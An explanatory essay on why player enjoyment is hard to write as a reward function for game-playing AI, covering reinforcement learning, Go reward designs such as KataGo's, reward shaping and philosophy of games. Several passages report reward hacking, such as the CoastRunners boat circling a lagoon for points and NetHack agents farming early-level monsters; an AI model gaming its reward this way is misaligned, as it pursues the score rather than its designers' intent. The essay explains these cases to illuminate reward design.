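# Rewarding fun instead of winning: why player enjoyment is hard to write as a target function for game-playing AI

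## What a reward function is, and why fun is a different target from winning

A game-playing AI is a program that chooses moves in a game, usually against a person or another program. Researchers have built such programs since the 1950s, starting with board games such as chess and draughts, and almost all of them were built to win. Most people, however, play games to enjoy themselves. *Beyond Adversarial* (Roberts, Riedl and Isbell, 2009) proposes that game AI should serve the player's experience, and notes that commercial developers already name fun as their main design concern. To train a program to do that, someone has to write a reward function (also called a target function), which is a rule that gives the learning program a number for what happens in the game.

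Suppose an adult plays draughts (checkers) with a seven-year-old. The adult could win in a few minutes but chooses not to. They leave a piece where the child can jump over it, wait while the child works out a double capture, and lose about as often as seems right. If a program whose only goal is to win takes the adult's place, it makes every capture that helps it win, and the game is soon over. The adult and the program no doubt differ in skill, but the difference that matters here is in their goals.

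### How a program learns from reward

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by acting and seeing what reward follows. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning, second edition*, the field's standard textbook, describes an agent that tries to maximise the total reward it receives from an environment it does not fully understand. Nobody shows the agent the right move, so it has to find it by trying.

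In draughts the loop runs like this. The state is the position of every piece on the board, together with whose turn it is. The agent picks an action, here a legal move, by following its policy, the rule that says how likely it is to choose each action in each state. The child replies, which produces a new state, and the reward function returns a number. For a program that plays only to win, that number is 0 on every move until the game ends, and then +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The whole sequence of states and moves from the first position to the last is a trajectory. Training consists of playing a great many games and adjusting the policy after them, so that the choices which tended to come before high totals become more likely. If $r_t$ is the reward after move $t$ and the game lasts $T$ moves, training searches for the policy $\pi$ that achieves

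$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T\,\right]$$

that is, the highest total reward on average over the games the policy leads to. Because the total is what counts, an agent can learn to give up a piece now for a win twenty moves later.

The same loop would train a program to lose, to keep its pieces on the left side of the board, or to make a child happy, if someone could write the $r_t$ for that goal. The designer expresses the goal through the reward function, and anything left out of that function has no direct influence on what the agent learns.

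Draughts is also a zero-sum game, meaning that the two players' scores always add up to zero. If the program scores +1, the child scores −1. Minimax search, the classic method for choosing moves in such games, relies on this. The program looks ahead through the possible moves and replies, assumes that the opponent will always choose the reply that is worst for the program, and takes the move that leaves it best off. Enjoyment isn't zero-sum, because the adult and the child can both have a good half hour or both have a miserable one. A program rewarded for the child's enjoyment would therefore no longer be working against the child in the way the score requires, even though they would still be playing draughts.

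Training can take a hundred thousand games, more than any child will sit through, so the agent usually plays against copies or earlier versions of itself. This is called self-play. It provides an opponent that improves as the agent does, and every game yields experience from both sides of the board. Draughts was one of the first games to which anyone applied it. Arthur Samuel's *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* describes a program that began with the rules, "a sense of direction" and an incomplete list of features that might matter. The list did not specify how much weight each feature deserved, or even whether it was good or bad. Part of the program's training came from games against a stable copy of itself. After 8 or 10 hours of machine play, it could play better than Samuel, and novices stood little chance against it. A 1962 photograph caption describes the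 machine as about to beat a human player and type out "Sorry, you lose", and is reproduced in the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*.

Self-play works without the child at the table because both players are programs and the rules determine the result of each game. A copy of the agent can make moves in place of a human opponent, but it has no enjoyment to report.

### Proxies, and what training does to them

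Someone who wants to train for the child's enjoyment therefore has to choose a proxy, which is a measurable quantity to optimise in place of the thing they want. A programmer might watch some family games, notice that children who capture a lot of pieces seem to have a better time, and give the program one point for each piece the child takes. The observation may be correct, and the new reward may even help at first, because the program begins to leave a piece exposed here and there, much as the adult does. But training continues as long as there are more points to gain, and the policy with the highest total gives away all twelve of its pieces in every game. A bright seven-year-old will probably stop playing against that program after two games, even though it gets a perfect score.

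This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward function in a way its designers did not want. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once someone optimises the measure. In the family games, captures went along with enjoyment because nobody was trying to produce captures. The child earned them, and earning them was presumably part of the pleasure.

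The twelve surrendered pieces are an invented case, but researchers have run into real ones with targets much simpler than a child's mood. Learning agents make so little progress towards the ending of *NetHack*, a dungeon game from 1987 (the ending is the "ascension" of the player's character), that researchers commonly train them on the game's score, which rises when the character kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. At a NetHack competition in 2021, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), many of the high-scoring agents had learned to stay in the early levels and kill monsters over and over. The game's makers had meant the score for human players, who have other reasons to move on to later levels.

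The second case is closer to fun, because the designers wanted the agent to move in a particular way. In Microsoft Research's *Designer-centered reinforcement learning*, an agent had to get round two walls to reach a goal. When rewarded only for speed, it scraped along the walls, which no human player would do. The researchers added a reward for keeping away from the walls, as a proxy for moving naturally. When they weighted that reward too heavily, the agent went to the spot farthest from any wall and stayed there, never reaching the goal. They remark that a style is much easier to recognise than to describe mathematically.

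### What a reward for fun can be attached to

So far the program has been the child's opponent, and the reward has governed its moves. This is the most obvious way to use a reward for fun, and much of the research takes it, treating a good policy as a pleasant way of playing the game. Commercial work often has a narrower aim than fun. In *Augmenting Game AI with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sestini, Bergdahl and colleagues (2026) trained the part of a football game's goalkeeper that decides where to stand, to make the goalkeeper more believable. They note that professional goalkeepers who cannot program could help to define the reward.

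An adult who finds it awkward to lose a game of draughts on purpose can instead start with eight pieces rather than twelve and play properly. This changes the game's settings, and a learning agent can also be rewarded for choosing settings that make the game fun. The agent is then more like a referee or a level designer than a player, choosing things such as how many pieces each side gets, how long the clock runs, or where the next gap in the floor should go. *The Fun Facets of Mario* takes this approach. It builds formulas for fun on the game designer Raph Koster's theory and applies them to generating levels for *Super Mario Bros*, a game in which the player runs and jumps through an obstacle course. One attraction of changing the settings is that any opponent can still try to win, so a child playing draughts can beat an adult who is really trying.

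Or the adult can fetch the child from next door to play instead. Online games do this when they choose which waiting players to match, and a program that makes these choices can learn from a reward like any other program. Its action is choosing who plays whom, and it doesn't control what happens after the match begins.

Players care whether they think their opponent is a person or a computer, as well as whether the match is even. Ito (2026), in *Game AI Not Fun?*, pooled 25 comparisons from nine studies of competitive play and found that people responded more favourably to human opponents than to computer ones, by 0.63 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). That figure is hard to interpret because it combines questionnaires with heart rate and facial muscle activity, and studies that changed only what players believed with studies in which the opponents really differed.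 One of the nine, by Weibel and colleagues (2008), offers a cleaner comparison, because everyone faced a computer-controlled opponent and only some believed it was a person. Those who did gave higher ratings, by about 0.6 standard deviations on two questionnaire measures, though the intervals run from roughly 0.1 to 1.1. Yokoi and Nakayachi, who also used only computer opponents, recorded whether people chose to play the same opponent again. They found no clear difference in any of three comparisons in a 2023 paper on a logic contest, but a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations in a 2025 paper on one-to-one games.

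There are few studies, and the effect seems to appear only in some games and with some measures. Where it does appear, two people can face the same opponent and enjoy the game to different degrees because of something outside the game state.

### Why winning is easy to specify and enjoyment is not

Winning is easy to write into a reward function because the rules define it and a program can compute it. Mitchell writes in *Writing Interesting AI* that the core of any rule book is the mechanics of play and the conditions for winning and losing. In draughts, a player wins when the opponent has no legal move, either because all their pieces are gone or because the rest are blocked. A programmer can turn that rule into a short piece of code that gives the same answer whoever is playing, without relying on anyone's opinion, and runs fast enough to judge millions of games of self-play.

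Enjoyment does not appear in the rules of draughts or on the board. A 2009 post on a blog at the University of California, Santa Cruz, *its all about fun and games*, argues that fun arises from experiences and not directly from games. Suppose the adult and the child play two games with exactly the same moves. The child is delighted with the result on Saturday, but bursts into tears on Sunday, when he or she is tired and an older brother is watching. A reward function whose only input is the trajectory has to give both games the same number, so it must be wrong about at least one of them. At best, it can be right on average, for children in general or for this child on most days. To do better, the program needs information from the player, such as an answer to a question, a facial expression or a request for another game, and each of these is also a proxy.

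Asking the child requires deciding what to ask about, and games researchers do not agree on that. Crawford and Brock (2024) observe in *Just Fun and Games?* that the word "fun" is everywhere in writing on game design but is rarely explained. Soraine and Carette (2025), in *The Many Views of Game-Related Experiences with the Experiential Tetrad*, report that researchers accept that a player's experience has several dimensions but disagree on what they are and how to define them. They cite a review by Borges and colleagues that counted 70 different constructs in the literature, including immersion, flow and presence. Only 22 appeared more than once, and those overlapped considerably. Some studies treat enjoyment as the same thing as flow, the state of being absorbed in a task that stretches one's abilities.

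Some of this disagreement exists because the field is young, and better questionnaires might reduce it. But some of it is about what makes a game worth playing. In common questionnaires, a higher score on each construct counts as a better experience, but Soraine and Carette object that frustration, anxiety and tension can make a game better. In one of their examples, a player of *Getting Over It*, a game about climbing a mountain, misses a hold, falls all the way back down, and later laughs about it with a sibling. A program rewarded for keeping frustration low would have prevented the fall.

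People also play the same game for different reasons. *Is it Fun?* (2022) summarises the designer Nicole Lazzaro's scheme, which has roughly these four kinds of fun: hard fun comes from overcoming a challenge, easy fun from exploring out of curiosity, serious fun from playing for some purpose beyond the game, and people fun from being with others. Each would lead to a different reward function for the program playing in the adult's place. If the child wants hard fun, the program should set up a double capture that is difficult to spot and let the child find it. If the child mainly wants the adult's company, the quality of the moves may hardly matter.

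## How win, loss and score difference are turned into rewards

A game of draughts ends in a win, a loss or a draw, with no score. Other games also have a score, so the designer has to decide whether the margin should affect the reward.

Much of the research on this question concerns Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually of 19 lines by 19, and score points for the parts of the board they control. Black moves first, so White receives a fixed number of extra points, the komi, which is often 7.5. Whoever has more points wins, and a win by half a point counts for as much as a win by eighty. If $x$ is the program's final score minus its opponent's, the win reward is

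$$R_{\text{win}}(x) = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } x > 0 \\ \;\;\,0 & \text{if } x = 0 \\ -1 & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

and the score-difference reward is simply $R_{\text{score}}(x) = x$. Both are zero-sum, and both pay nothing until the game is over.

Minimax search gives every finished position its reward and then works backwards. If $s_a$ is the position that move $a$ leads to, the value of a position $s$ is

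$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if the program is to move} \\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if the opponent is to move} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the program is choosing between a quiet move and a sharp one. The opponent has two replies to each. After the quiet move, the program wins by either 2 points or 6. After the sharp move, it either wins by 12 or loses by 3. Minimax assumes the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program, so it values the quiet move at 2 and the sharp one at −3. The program therefore plays the quiet move, even against a beginner who would almost certainly miss the winning reply. The assumption is about right against another strong program, but a seven-year-old may have other goals, such as getting a king as early as possible, which the formula doesn't take into account.

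### When a bigger win is a riskier one

Go is far too large to search to the end, so modern programs look ahead along the more promising lines and use a neural network to estimate how the game will turn out from there. Because they choose moves based on probabilities, rewarding wins and rewarding score difference can lead to different choices.

Suppose move A wins by 1 point with probability 0.95 and otherwise loses by 1. Move B wins by 20 with probability 0.80 and otherwise loses by 10. If the reward is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, A is worth $0.95 - 0.05 = 0.90$ and B is worth $0.80 - 0.20 = 0.60$, so the program plays A. If the reward is the score difference, A is worth $0.95 \times 1 - 0.05 \times 1 = 0.9$ and B is worth $0.80 \times 20 - 0.20 \times 10 = 14$, so the program plays B and loses four times as often as it would with A.

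A designer who cares about both winning and the margin of victory can combine them, for example by giving the winner a reward of $1 + \gamma m$ and the loser the negative of that, where $m$ is the margin and $\gamma$ is the extra reward for each point of it. The expected reward is then $0.90 + 0.90\gamma$ for A and $0.60 + 14\gamma$ for B.

| Reward | Move A | Move B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 0.90 | 0.60 | A |
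| Mixture, $\gamma = 0.01$ | 0.91 | 0.74 | A |
| Mixture, $\gamma = 0.05$ | 0.95 | 1.30 | B |
| Score difference | 0.90 | 14.00 | B |

The choice flips at a $\gamma$ of about 0.023. The rules of Go don't determine whether the designer should set $\gamma$ above or below that value, and the better setting may differ from one game to another.

Maximizing the score and maximizing the chance of winning conflict only because of uncertainty. Go has no element of chance, so a player who could calculate everything would know the exact margin each move guarantees. A move that guarantees the largest possible margin also guarantees a win whenever one is available, so a perfect player trained on score would win every game that a perfect player trained on winning would win. Real programs can't calculate everything, so they have to trade the chance of winning against the size of the win.

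### What Go programs do with a lead

AlphaGo and its successors, the DeepMind programs that first reached superhuman strength at Go, were rewarded only for winning. If such a program is so far ahead that it wins with probability 0.999 whether it defends a corner or gives it up, both moves earn the same expected reward, so nothing in its training favours keeping the points. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) reports that these programs choose inferior moves when ahead and often win by a small margin. It also reports that they play badly in handicap games, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. Because the reward ignores points, a person who loses to one of these programs by a point and a half may wrongly think the game was close.

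Giving points away can also make the program lose, because its advantage can shrink gradually, as Schmidt, Moran and colleagues (2020) point out in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric*. The estimated chance of winning gives little warning of this. *Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) describes handicap games in which Black's lead in points shrinks steadily while the estimate stays above 90%, then suddenly switches to White. A one-point mistake might move the estimate by 5 percentage points early in a game and by 50 late on. People find the lost point much easier to understand than the change in the estimate.

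The obvious remedy is to train on score difference, but for years Go programmers believed, without much published evidence, that this did not work. Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues (2022) tried it on a 9×9 board in *Leela Zero Score*. They replaced the win reward with the score difference in an open-source copy of AlphaGo's later design and ran 1.4 million games of self-play. They also switched off resignation and had to remove a rule that let the program pass as soon as passing would win, because there might still be points to collect.

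The resulting program played sensible but not very good Go. It lost 14 of 15 games to Carlo Metta, a strong amateur and one of the paper's co-authors, although it held a clear advantage in several of them. It was reluctant to sacrifice a few stones for a better result. In balanced positions it also misjudged the odds and, as with move B, repeatedly tried to enlarge its lead when it could have settled for a narrow win, and lost the game by overreaching.

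The score-trained program was rated about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, a similar program trained on wins. A 400-point gap on the Elo scale corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so the score-trained program would be expected to win roughly one game in 5,600. This was a single training run, and the score reward was not the only influence on the program, because the researchers kept each new version of the network only if it won enough games, regardless of margin. The comparison also measured wins, which favours the program trained on them. But a good enough score-maximiser would win too, and a gap this large is hard to attribute to the choice of measure.

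More successful programs kept the win as the main goal and accounted for points differently. *SAI* (2019) uses imaginary bonus points. To aim for a win by $n$ points, the program subtracts $n$ from its own score and maximises its chance of still winning. With 10 points subtracted, move A never wins and move B wins 80% of the time, so the program chooses B. With nothing subtracted, it chooses A.

KataGo, an open-source program that many people use to study their own games, adds a score term with a limit on how much it can be worth. David Wu gives the formula in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019). For a final score difference $x$, the program's search maximises the expected value of

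$$u(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x) + c \cdot \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{x - x_0}{b}\right)$$

Here $\operatorname{sign}(x)$ is the win reward, as before, and $b$ is the width of the board. The weight $c$ was 0.5 for the first two days of training and 0.4 afterwards. At the start of each search, KataGo sets $x_0$ to the score it currently predicts. The arctangent curve is steepest near $x_0$ and flattens out on both sides, so a likely gain of a few points is worth pursuing, but an unlikely gain of sixty adds little more than a gain of forty. The score term never exceeds $c$, however large the margin.

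With $c = 0.5$, $b = 19$ and $x_0 = 0$, the score term adds about 0.02 to move A and 0.18 to move B. The totals are roughly 0.92 and 0.78, so the program still plays A. But when two moves are equally likely to win, the term favours the one that keeps more points, which the win reward could not do. Wu reports adding the term to make KataGo more useful for analysing human games and for playing with handicaps.

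Current practice still follows this pattern. KataGo's sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, lists default weights of 1.0 for winning and 0.10 and 0.30 for two score terms. The score weights add up to the same 0.4 that Wu used in 2019. Volunteers are still training the program, and its project page lists more than 95 million training games in the current run and a very strong new network released in April 2026. Researchers use KataGo's score estimates because the chance of winning barely changes between moves once a position is lopsided, as AlphaGo's endgames first showed. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (2026), which builds test positions for Go-playing language models, therefore compares candidate moves by KataGo's predicted score lead, then also applies conditions on the chance of winning.

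### Ranking results instead of pricing them

Wu tuned his curve by hand, and anyone using it for another game would have to retune it. Schmidt and colleagues looked for a reward that doesn't require the designer to set a value for each point. The designer only has to rank the outcomes, for example from the heaviest defeat to the biggest win. When a game ends, the program compares its outcome with those of recent training games and calculates the fraction $f$ that ended worse for its side. The reward is $2f - 1$, which ranges from −1 to +1.

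An outcome that beats nearly everything in the recent record earns close to +1. As the program improves, the record improves with it, and the same outcome earns less. This creates a difficulty, because the neural network in an AlphaGo-style program normally learns to predict the reward, and here the reward for a given outcome keeps changing. Schmidt and colleagues therefore had the network predict the outcome itself and looked up its current rank afterwards. In their example, the network gives a 0.60 chance of winning in 11 more moves, 0.35 of losing in 14 and 0.05 of a draw. If $F$ is the current ranking, the position is worth

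$$0.60\,F(\text{win in 11}) + 0.35\,F(\text{loss in 14}) + 0.05\,F(\text{draw})$$

The program's recent results, rather than a weight set by hand, determine how much a bigger margin is worth relative to a win. If the program lost 5 of its last 100 games by more than ten points, lost 80 by one point, won 13 by ten points and won 2 by more than twenty, a one-point win beats 85 of those games and a twenty-point win beats 98, so the bigger margin adds little. Move A, the safer one-point win, scores 0.81 and move B, the riskier twenty-point win, scores 0.79, so the program chooses A. If the 80 one-point losses had been one-point wins, a one-point win would beat only 5 games. Move A would then score 0.05 and B would still score 0.79, so the program would choose B.

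Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on a small game with two chess kings on a board three squares wide and nine long. A player wins by reaching the far end or capturing the other king. There are no points, so the secondary aim was to win quickly and lose slowly. They compared four rewards:

- a primitive reward of +1, 0 or −1
- a hand-tuned reward that falls steadily from +1 for an instant win to 0 for a game that runs out of time, with the same pattern in negative for losses
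- the ranking reward
- the ranking reward with a bonus for winning, which made the step from a loss to a win larger than ranking alone would make it

After every 25 games of self-play, each program played 18 games against a perfect opponent. The researchers scored these games with the hand-tuned reward and called the shortfall from perfect play "demerits". A score of 0 demerits means perfect play, and 18 would mean losing every game immediately.

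The programs with the primitive reward never settled at 0 demerits. They were slow to unlearn moves that let a game run out of time, and at the end of training they still did not hold out as long as they could in lost positions. Those with the hand-tuned reward reached perfect play quickly, but they had trained on the same formula used to score them. The ranking program played randomly at first because it had no record to compare against, then learned quickly without training on that formula. Adding the bonus made learning faster at first, but the program then got stuck for a while near 5 demerits, making moves that kept a winning position without finishing the game. The bonus also reintroduces a number that someone has to choose.

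The result is encouraging for such a small game, where play can be measured against a perfect opponent. Schmidt and colleagues thought the method would suit Go but did not try it there.

### Rewards before the end of the game

A reward that arrives only at the end of a game is hard to learn from, because a beginner program may play thousands of games without learning which of its moves were good. Designers therefore often add rewards for events during the game. Kliem and Dasgupta (2023), in *Reward Shaping for Improved Learning in Real-time Strategy Game Play*, trained programs on a two-player version of capture the flag played on water. The attacker gets 1 point for grabbing the flag and 2 more for bringing it home, and the defender loses the same amounts. If the defender tags the attacker before the grab, the defender gains 2 points and the attacker loses 1; after the grab, the defender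 gains 1 and the attacker loses 2.

Under these rewards, an attacker finishes with −1 whether caught on the way to the flag or on the way back with it (+1, then −2), so an attacker near the flag faces no extra penalty for trying to grab it. A defender who tags the attacker early finishes with 2 points, while one who tags late finishes with 0. The two players' points do not always add up to zero, though what helps one still hurts the other.

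Kliem and Dasgupta then added smaller rewards for getting into useful positions, a practice known as reward shaping. They report that their programs learned faster and scored higher. But a program may pursue the extra rewards at the expense of winning. Suppose a draughts program gets +1 for winning, −1 for losing and an extra 0.1 for every piece it takes. Four extra captures are then worth 0.4, the same as a 20-percentage-point increase in its chance of winning, so the program will sometimes accept a lower chance of winning to get them.

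Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 how to avoid this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which is a rough guess at how promising the state is. When play moves from $s$ to $s'$, the program receives its ordinary reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is now the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which each later reward counts for less than the one before. Added up over a game of $T$ moves, with the same discounting, almost everything cancels:

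$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the condition that the potential must be zero in every finished position. The total shaping reward in the return is then $-\Phi(s_0)$. This number depends only on the starting position, so it cannot make one policy better than another.

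In draughts, with no discounting, the potential could be 0.1 times the program's lead in pieces. Taking a piece then adds 0.1 to the reward, losing one subtracts 0.1, and the last move of the game brings the sum of these extra rewards back to zero. The program gets early feedback that captures are useful, but a capture raises its total reward only if it helps the program win.

The converse also holds. As *Robusta* (2021) restates it, for any added reward that does not have this form, there is some game and some ordinary reward for which every policy that is best under the new total is wrong for the original goal. A different bonus may do no harm in a particular game, but there is no general guarantee. Even for rewards of this form, the guarantee covers only which policy is best. How quickly a program finds that policy still depends on how well the designer chose the potential.

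If a program that plays to win were given a bonus for pleasing its opponent, and the bonus took the potential form, the program's best policy would still be to win. To make the program play differently once it has fully learned the game, the bonus has to change the goal, and the theorem then no longer guarantees that a badly chosen bonus is harmless.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives an example of a badly chosen reward. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, most people try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress. OpenAI trained an agent on the game's score, assuming that this would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. Although it caught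 fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

Each lap brought the boat back to the same place with more points than before. With a potential-based reward, single steps around a loop can still earn something, but no policy can raise its total by going round, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. A potential that measured progress along the course would have rewarded the boat for going forward and penalized it for going back. OpenAI's agent would still have needed a main reward for finishing the race, which it didn't have.

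None of these functions has a term for the other player's experience. The opponent affects the reward only through moves, points and events on the board or track, and this is true even of the collision penalties in Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's car-racing program. KataGo's configuration file has a few settings that accommodate human players. A half-point bonus discourages the program from wasting time at the end of a game and from choosing moves that are equal in points but "a bit more unfriendly to humans". Another setting makes it move faster when it is winning easily. These settings are a programmer's sensible guesses about what annoys people, and they stay the same whoever is playing.

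## Why playing against a very strong opponent can defeat the point of the game

A program trained to win has the same goal as its human opponent, so it isn't obvious why playing against it would spoil the game. The philosophers Bernard Suits and C. Thi Nguyen offer an explanation that starts with why people try to win games at all.

### Trying to win for the sake of the struggle

Suits gave his account of games in *The Grasshopper* (1978). The Marginalian (2026) quotes his short definition of playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". The obstacles are essential in a game, although outside games people think it irrational to put obstacles in their own way for no reason.

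Draughts illustrates Suits's longer definition. A player wants to reach a state that anyone could describe without knowing the game, such as a board with none of the other side's pieces on it. Suits calls this the prelusory goal ("lusory" comes from the Latin for play). An adult could reach it at once by sweeping the child's pieces onto the floor. The rules forbid that and allow only slower means, and the players accept the rules because there would be no game without them. Winning, which Suits calls the lusory goal, means reaching the prelusory goal by the permitted means, and it makes sense only within the game. He adds that the goal of taking part is, strictly speaking, not part of the game. A child might play because it is raining or because a grandparent is visiting, and neither reason is in the rules of draughts.

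Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, doubts that this covers every game, since some make-believe games have no obstacles, but he keeps it as a description of contests. He then distinguishes two reasons for trying to win. In achievement play, a person wants the win itself or something that follows from it, such as prize money. In striving play, a person temporarily takes on the goal of winning for the sake of the struggle. A person can do both at once, such as by playing poker for both the money and the pleasure of working out the odds.

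Nguyen's main evidence that striving play exists is a class of games he calls stupid games, in which failing is the fun part, but only if players are trying to succeed. In Twister, players try to keep their balance, and the funniest moment comes when everybody collapses in a heap. Nguyen points out in *Précis of Games* that falling on purpose isn't funny, so people who play Twister for the collapse must try to prevent it. If they can do that, people can try hard to win without caring about winning once the game is over.

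Nguyen also claims that achievement players cannot properly play stupid games, which seems too strong. A competitive nine-year-old may badly want to win at Twister and still laugh as much as everyone else after falling over. But the argument requires only that some people choose Twister for the fun of falling over, and most readers will have met someone who does.

His other example is a choice made outside the game. Nguyen took up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. Suppose they are evenly matched, and a professional offers free lessons to him alone. Someone who wanted as many wins as possible would accept. Nguyen thinks he could reasonably refuse, because the lessons would make the matches one-sided and no longer enjoyable. He might still be an achievement player who values only hard-won victories, but that explanation is much less plausible for another of his stupid games,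 Bag on Your Head, in which players stumble around with paper bags over their heads, trying to pull off one another's. The last person still wearing a bag wins, but few people would count it as an accomplishment to be left groping around an empty floor while the others try not to laugh.

Striving play therefore looks real. Nguyen believes it is also commonplace, but he supports this with examples rather than with a count of players.

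### Two layers of goals

On this account, a game between two people has two layers of goals. The inner layer is the contest, which is zero-sum. The outer layer is each person's reasons for playing, which don't have to conflict. Nguyen and his wife can't both win a match, but they can both get exercise and have a good time.

An agent rewarded only for winning has the inner layer as its whole objective. A person who tries just as hard to win can still consider the outer layer before and after the match, and can turn down lessons, offer a head start or suggest a different game. The agent would take every available lesson, and self-play gives it the equivalent of a hundred thousand lessons that its opponent doesn't get. During a game, it may choose the same moves as a person playing wholeheartedly, but nothing in its training limited how strong it would be when the game began.

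Players don't always keep the score separate from their reasons for playing. Philosophers replying to Nguyen have described a racquetball player who gives his opponent the benefit of the doubt over a close serve and doesn't press too hard on a weakness he has noticed. His wish for a friendly afternoon changes how he plays, much as it does for the adult who leaves a piece where the child can jump over it. *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in "Games"* objects more generally that Nguyen relies on an enduring self with its own goals, even though his own discussion calls such a self into question. The distinction between the score and the reasons for playing holds despite both objections, although a real player may act on a mixture of the two.

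### Why the opponent still has to try

Nguyen tells a story that suggests what could go wrong with the obvious fix, which is to reward the agent for the person's enjoyment instead of for winning. A friend's ten-year-old son was beating his father at Monopoly, and enjoying it so much that whenever the father was about to lose, the boy offered him free cash to keep the game going. Nguyen thinks the story is funny because the boy has missed something essential about playing games. He is directly pursuing his reason for playing, when he should have put it out of his mind and finished the game. A player who always did this would give up every win within reach to prolong the struggle, and could never become fully absorbed in it.

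An agent rewarded for the other player's enjoyment is in much the same position as the boy. If the person has most fun when the game is close, the agent will learn to make whatever concessions keep it close. Nguyen, though, is writing about a player's own absorption in the game, which a program may not have, so applying his point to an opponent also requires Suits's idea of obstacles. In draughts, the main obstacle is the other player's effort to win. If the program isn't trying to win, a child who discovers that it let them make the double capture may feel that there was nothing to overcome.

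How much this matters depends partly on whether the child finds out. Players see their opponent's moves but can only guess at the goal behind them, so if a program left pieces exposed exactly as a weak player does by mistake, the child would face the same problems. Some people would still mind, because they wanted to win and not just to believe they had won. They might feel the same way if they learned that someone had fixed a race in their favour. Others would be happy with a good game. But someone who plays the same program fifty times has many chances to notice.

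The designer therefore wants an opponent that tries to win but is no stronger than the person would like. In the racquetball example, Nguyen achieves this by keeping his strength down before the match, then trying as hard as he can during it. A program could do the same with two rewards, one for winning that guides its moves and another for enjoyment that sets its strength. This doesn't settle what strength the person would like, and experiments would be needed to find out whether people prefer even games.

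### How predictable a mismatch is

The Elo scale makes it possible to calculate how far a difference in strength removes doubt about the result. If the weaker player's rating is $D$ points below the stronger player's, and we ignore draws, the weaker player's expected score, here simply the chance of winning, is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{D/400}}$$

The information in the result, measured in bits, is

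$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is the average surprise on learning who won. It is 1 bit when both players are equally likely to win, and falls towards 0 as one player's win becomes more certain.

| Rating gap | Weaker player's expected score | Games per win, on average | Information in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 bit |
| 400 | 0.09 | 11 | 0.44 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 317 | 0.03 bits |

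A player rated 1,000 points below their opponent would win about once every two years if they played three games a week. If both players know the gap, there can't be much suspense about who will win.

The last column measures how uncertain the result is before the first move, not how much fun the game is. A coin toss carries a full bit but isn't much fun. Two equal players can have a dull game that one of them loses in the opening, while a beginner who is sure to lose to KataGo may have no idea whether the margin will be forty points or ninety. The child at the draughts board may care more about getting a king than about the result or the margin. Players can also feel suspense only about what they themselves think is in doubt, which may differ a good deal from what the ratings imply.

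### OpenAI Five and Lee Sedol

In April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five, its system for Dota 2, a computer game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. The system had beaten the world champion team earlier that month. Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Under the Elo formula, a gap of about 890 points would produce that win rate, and each result carried about 0.05 bits of information. The win rate is an average over a wide range of opponents, and a single team was responsible for 10 of the 42 losses.

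OpenAI's tally, which Packt Hub reproduces, shows that people abandoned 3,140 of the games they lost, or 44%. Some of them surely weren't enjoying themselves, but others may have lost their connection or conceded a game that was already decided. The tally has no comparable figure for matches between people. The system won 99.0% of the games that people didn't abandon.

Mismatches can also shorten the game. OpenAI reports that at an earlier public event, the system beat a team of audience volunteers within 14 minutes, whereas an even match generally takes about 45.

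During the same four days in April, people played 35,466 cooperative games with the system's programs as teammates, nearly five times the number of competitive games. They may have preferred having such strong players on their own side, and cooperative games may also have been easier to start, but nobody seems to have asked them why. The competitive games had a purpose besides entertainment, because OpenAI had invited the public to help find out whether clever strategies could exploit the system. A player who came to look for a weakness could lose several times and still be satisfied.

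Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, lost to AlphaGo by four games to one in 2016 and retired three years later. He told the Yonhap news agency that even if he became number one, there was "an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019). In a later interview with the *New York Times*, reprinted in The Star as *Defeated by AI, a legend in the board game Go warns* (2024), he said he retired because he could no longer enjoy the game.

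The same interview shows how little we can learn about enjoyment from the Elo calculation. Lee had accepted the match because he thought it would be fun, on the presumption that he would win, and the possibility of losing didn't occur to him. By his own estimate, then, the result would provide almost no information, but he still looked forward to the match.

AlphaGo didn't change how strong his human opponents were, so he could still have had close games against them, with as much suspense as before. By his account, he lost the prospect of being the best, which in Nguyen's terms belongs to achievement play. But he had also regarded Go as an art in which a player's personality and style show, and he found it disconcerting to have no human opponent whose thoughts and feelings he could try to read. That concern sounds closer to striving play, and it has as much to do with AlphaGo being a machine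 as with its strength.

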